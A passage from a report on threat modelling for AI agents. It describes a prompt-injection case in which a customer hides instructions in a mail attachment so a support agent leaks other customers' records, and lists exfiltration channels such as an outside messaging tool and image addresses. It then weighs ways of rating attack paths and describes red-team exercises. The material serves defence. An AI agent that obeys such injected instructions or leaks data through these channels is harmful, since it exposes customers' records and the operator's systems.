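Van hamme and colleagues found the same thing in their main example. A developer runs OpenClaw to answer support mail for a booking platform, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records. The researchers rated the risk very high, 9 on their scale. They then placed the agent's command tool in a container without a network connection, a common precaution.

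This stopped the agent from sending records with a command. But the risk stayed at 9 because the agent's messaging tool ran outside the container and could still send mail. The developer's chat program also loaded images automatically, which could leak data contained in an image address. The risk fell to moderate (3) only with a list of permitted mail recipients and a filter that removed suspicious addresses from the agent's answers. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measured attack rates, but the software did have these open channels.

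### Grading the evidence

Varnholt's graph treats a path that criminals have used and one that somebody thought of on a Tuesday afternoon alike. Matsuoka's four levels of evidence help to tell them apart:

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions | AgentWorm |
| B | A real product or published file shows the weakness, without proof of malice or wide occurrence | EchoLeak |
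| C | A confirmed incident, a malicious file in circulation or a real compromise | The Drift thefts |
| D | A hypothesis without a reproducible observation | Design text leaving in a purchase request |

A confirmed incident (C) is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration (A), and D is the weakest level, so the letters aren't in order of strength. An attack can be rated C without doing its intended damage. Matsuoka rates the Amazon Q extension incident C because an official release contained the destructive instruction, even though the instruction never ran.

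The levels apply to single steps, and Matsuoka's rule is that "evidence grades do not compose upward". If three steps have each occurred in separate incidents, the path that joins them is still a hypothesis until a single incident includes all three. Varnholt gives KM level C because UNC6508 used an administrator account to copy mail. The paths that end in P get level D.

Varnholt can check two of the conditions without published evidence. It can search the shared store to see whether S is true, and read the inspection plan to check U. A team can easily spend a week discussing papers about poisoned stores before anyone checks the team's own store.

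A low level is also no reason to ignore a path. Investigators can confirm only the attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet methods will tend to stay at A or D longer.

### Why multiplied guesses mislead

The managing director would like a single number. Suppose the team guesses probabilities of 30% for I, 50% for R and 20% for P. Multiplying these gives the path IRP a probability of 3%.

This is correct only if the conditions are independent. The engineers who correspond most with suppliers, and whose assistants therefore read the most outside text, may be the same people who work on the new blades and send purchase requests. Without knowledge of how the conditions are related, the three guesses allow any value between

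$$\max(0,\;0.3+0.5+0.2-2)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(0.3,\,0.5,\,0.2)=20\%.$$

Errors in the guesses multiply too. If each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.4% to 24%, even with full independence.

The attacker also reacts to what Varnholt does. Suppose three routes would succeed with probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%, and Varnholt closes the first. An attacker who would have taken that route now takes the second, so their chance of success falls only from 10% to 6%. Adding up the probabilities would overstate the benefit, because the total halves from 20% to 10%.

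Van hamme and colleagues avoid multiplication. Within each objective, such as steering the agent or getting data out, they take the easiest method. Across the objectives that must all succeed, they take the lowest of these values:

$$L=\min_j\,\max_i\,L_{ij},$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the rating of method $i$ for objective $j$. The minimum corresponds to the 20% in the example above, so the rule is cautious about dependence between objectives. It can be too optimistic about alternatives, because an attacker with five mediocre methods has a better chance than one with a single mediocre method. Van hamme and colleagues therefore also look at the total number of open routes.

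Experts who follow the same scoring instructions can agree closely. Aviv and colleagues had eight people score 25 threats independently, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. This shows that the instructions are clear, but not that the scores predict attacks, since nobody compared them with any.

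#### Attacker cost

Varnholt can instead estimate what each path would cost the attacker and look at the cheapest. In an invented example, KM costs €5,000, FS costs €15,000 and the paths through an assistant cost €25,000. A gateway that raised the cost of the assistant paths to €60,000 would still leave the attacker a path costing €5,000. Restricting the contractor's rights would raise the lowest cost to €15,000, so the company does that first.

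The money and time an attack takes are easier to discuss than its probability, because people can ask what a stolen login sells for or how long a rehearsal takes. These estimates go out of date quickly, though, as agent frameworks reduce the labour. An attacker may also have spent some of that money or time already. The operator in the Greek intrusion arrived with years-old keys, so the first steps took almost no further money or time.

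#### Reachable damage

Another approach is to assume that the attacker has already compromised one part of the system and work out how much they could do from there. With the procurement agent's login, they could place orders for €40,000 a day, or €120,000 over a three-day weekend, and search about 400,000 documents. This doesn't require estimating how likely the theft is, and it also shows how much harm the agent could do by mistake.

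Simple restrictions can lower this measure substantially. In another of Van hamme and colleagues' scenarios, where the agent damages booking records, a read-only database login reduced the risk from high (6) to moderate (3). But the measure treats an easy intrusion and a nearly impossible one alike, and relying on it alone would always favour removing more access, even if that made the agent useless. The cost of a cracked blade in a customer's turbine is also hard to estimate.

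Varnholt uses reachable damage to decide which positions to protect, and attacker cost to decide the order of work. It records the reasoning behind each figure so that the next team can challenge it.

### Exercises that start after the break-in

Testers who start outside the company may spend their whole budget getting in. If their injection fails, Varnholt also learns little about whether a similar one would work a week later. The six agencies warn that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend rehearsing the response to a compromised agent, attacking multi-agent systems as a whole, and chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

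Varnholt's exercises assume that the attacker already controls one agent or supplier. In the first, a tester gets the procurement agent's login and works from the small firm's server for a day, with the firm's written consent. A fictitious supplier receives all the orders. The team records what the tester can read and change, when somebody notices, how long it takes to stop the agent, and whether the buyers can order forgings by hand the next morning.

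The tester searches the shared store and finds meeting minutes in which an engineer explained the cooling channels in his own words. The software blocks text by matching its wording, so it let the minutes through. Condition S is therefore still open, and the set of three controls has failed.

Varnholt gives the procurement agent its own store, containing only purchasing documents, which closes FS. The assistants can still find the minutes, however, so ISW and ISP remain. The company cannot block S reliably, so it blocks both W and P instead. It buys the gateway, which was a poor first purchase but is now necessary, and has a buyer read every purchase request that an assistant passes on.

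In the second exercise, testers make the coding agent propose 20 wrong dimensions over a month, in programs for a dummy part that no machine is allowed to cut. Engineers approve five of them. The estimated rate for condition G is therefore 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. This estimate is imprecise but much better than a guess, although engineers who have heard about the exercise will check more carefully than usual.

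The third is a tabletop exercise held late on a Friday. In the scenario, an attacker has the contractor's login, and the contractor also runs the system that would block it. The participants discover that nobody at Varnholt knows the emergency password.

Automated checks can find some threats between exercises. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for the payment protocol and tried it on their own test system, where it found 14 of 18 applicable threats. The four it missed all involved manipulating what an agent understood while leaving the signatures valid. Those are the cases where a company most needs a person who knows what the order should contain.

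### When to reopen the model

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions once and never again, while other agents came to depend on it. Varnholt lists the events that reopen its model:

- Somebody adds a connector, tool or skill, or lets an agent do something without approval.
- One agent starts to use another's output.
- A supplier changes its model, its hosting or its owner, or reports a theft.
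- A step that the team had graded A or D turns up in a confirmed incident.
- An exercise or a real event follows a path that isn't in the graph.
- An asset becomes more valuable, for instance because Varnholt wins a military order.

The team reviews the affected part of the model after each change and the whole model once a year, because ten small changes can each look harmless but create a risk together. The purchasing department is not allowed to pay for a new connector until the head of IT has added it to the drawing. The first request arrives three weeks later, when the buyers ask to have the procurement agent confirm deliveries by text message.
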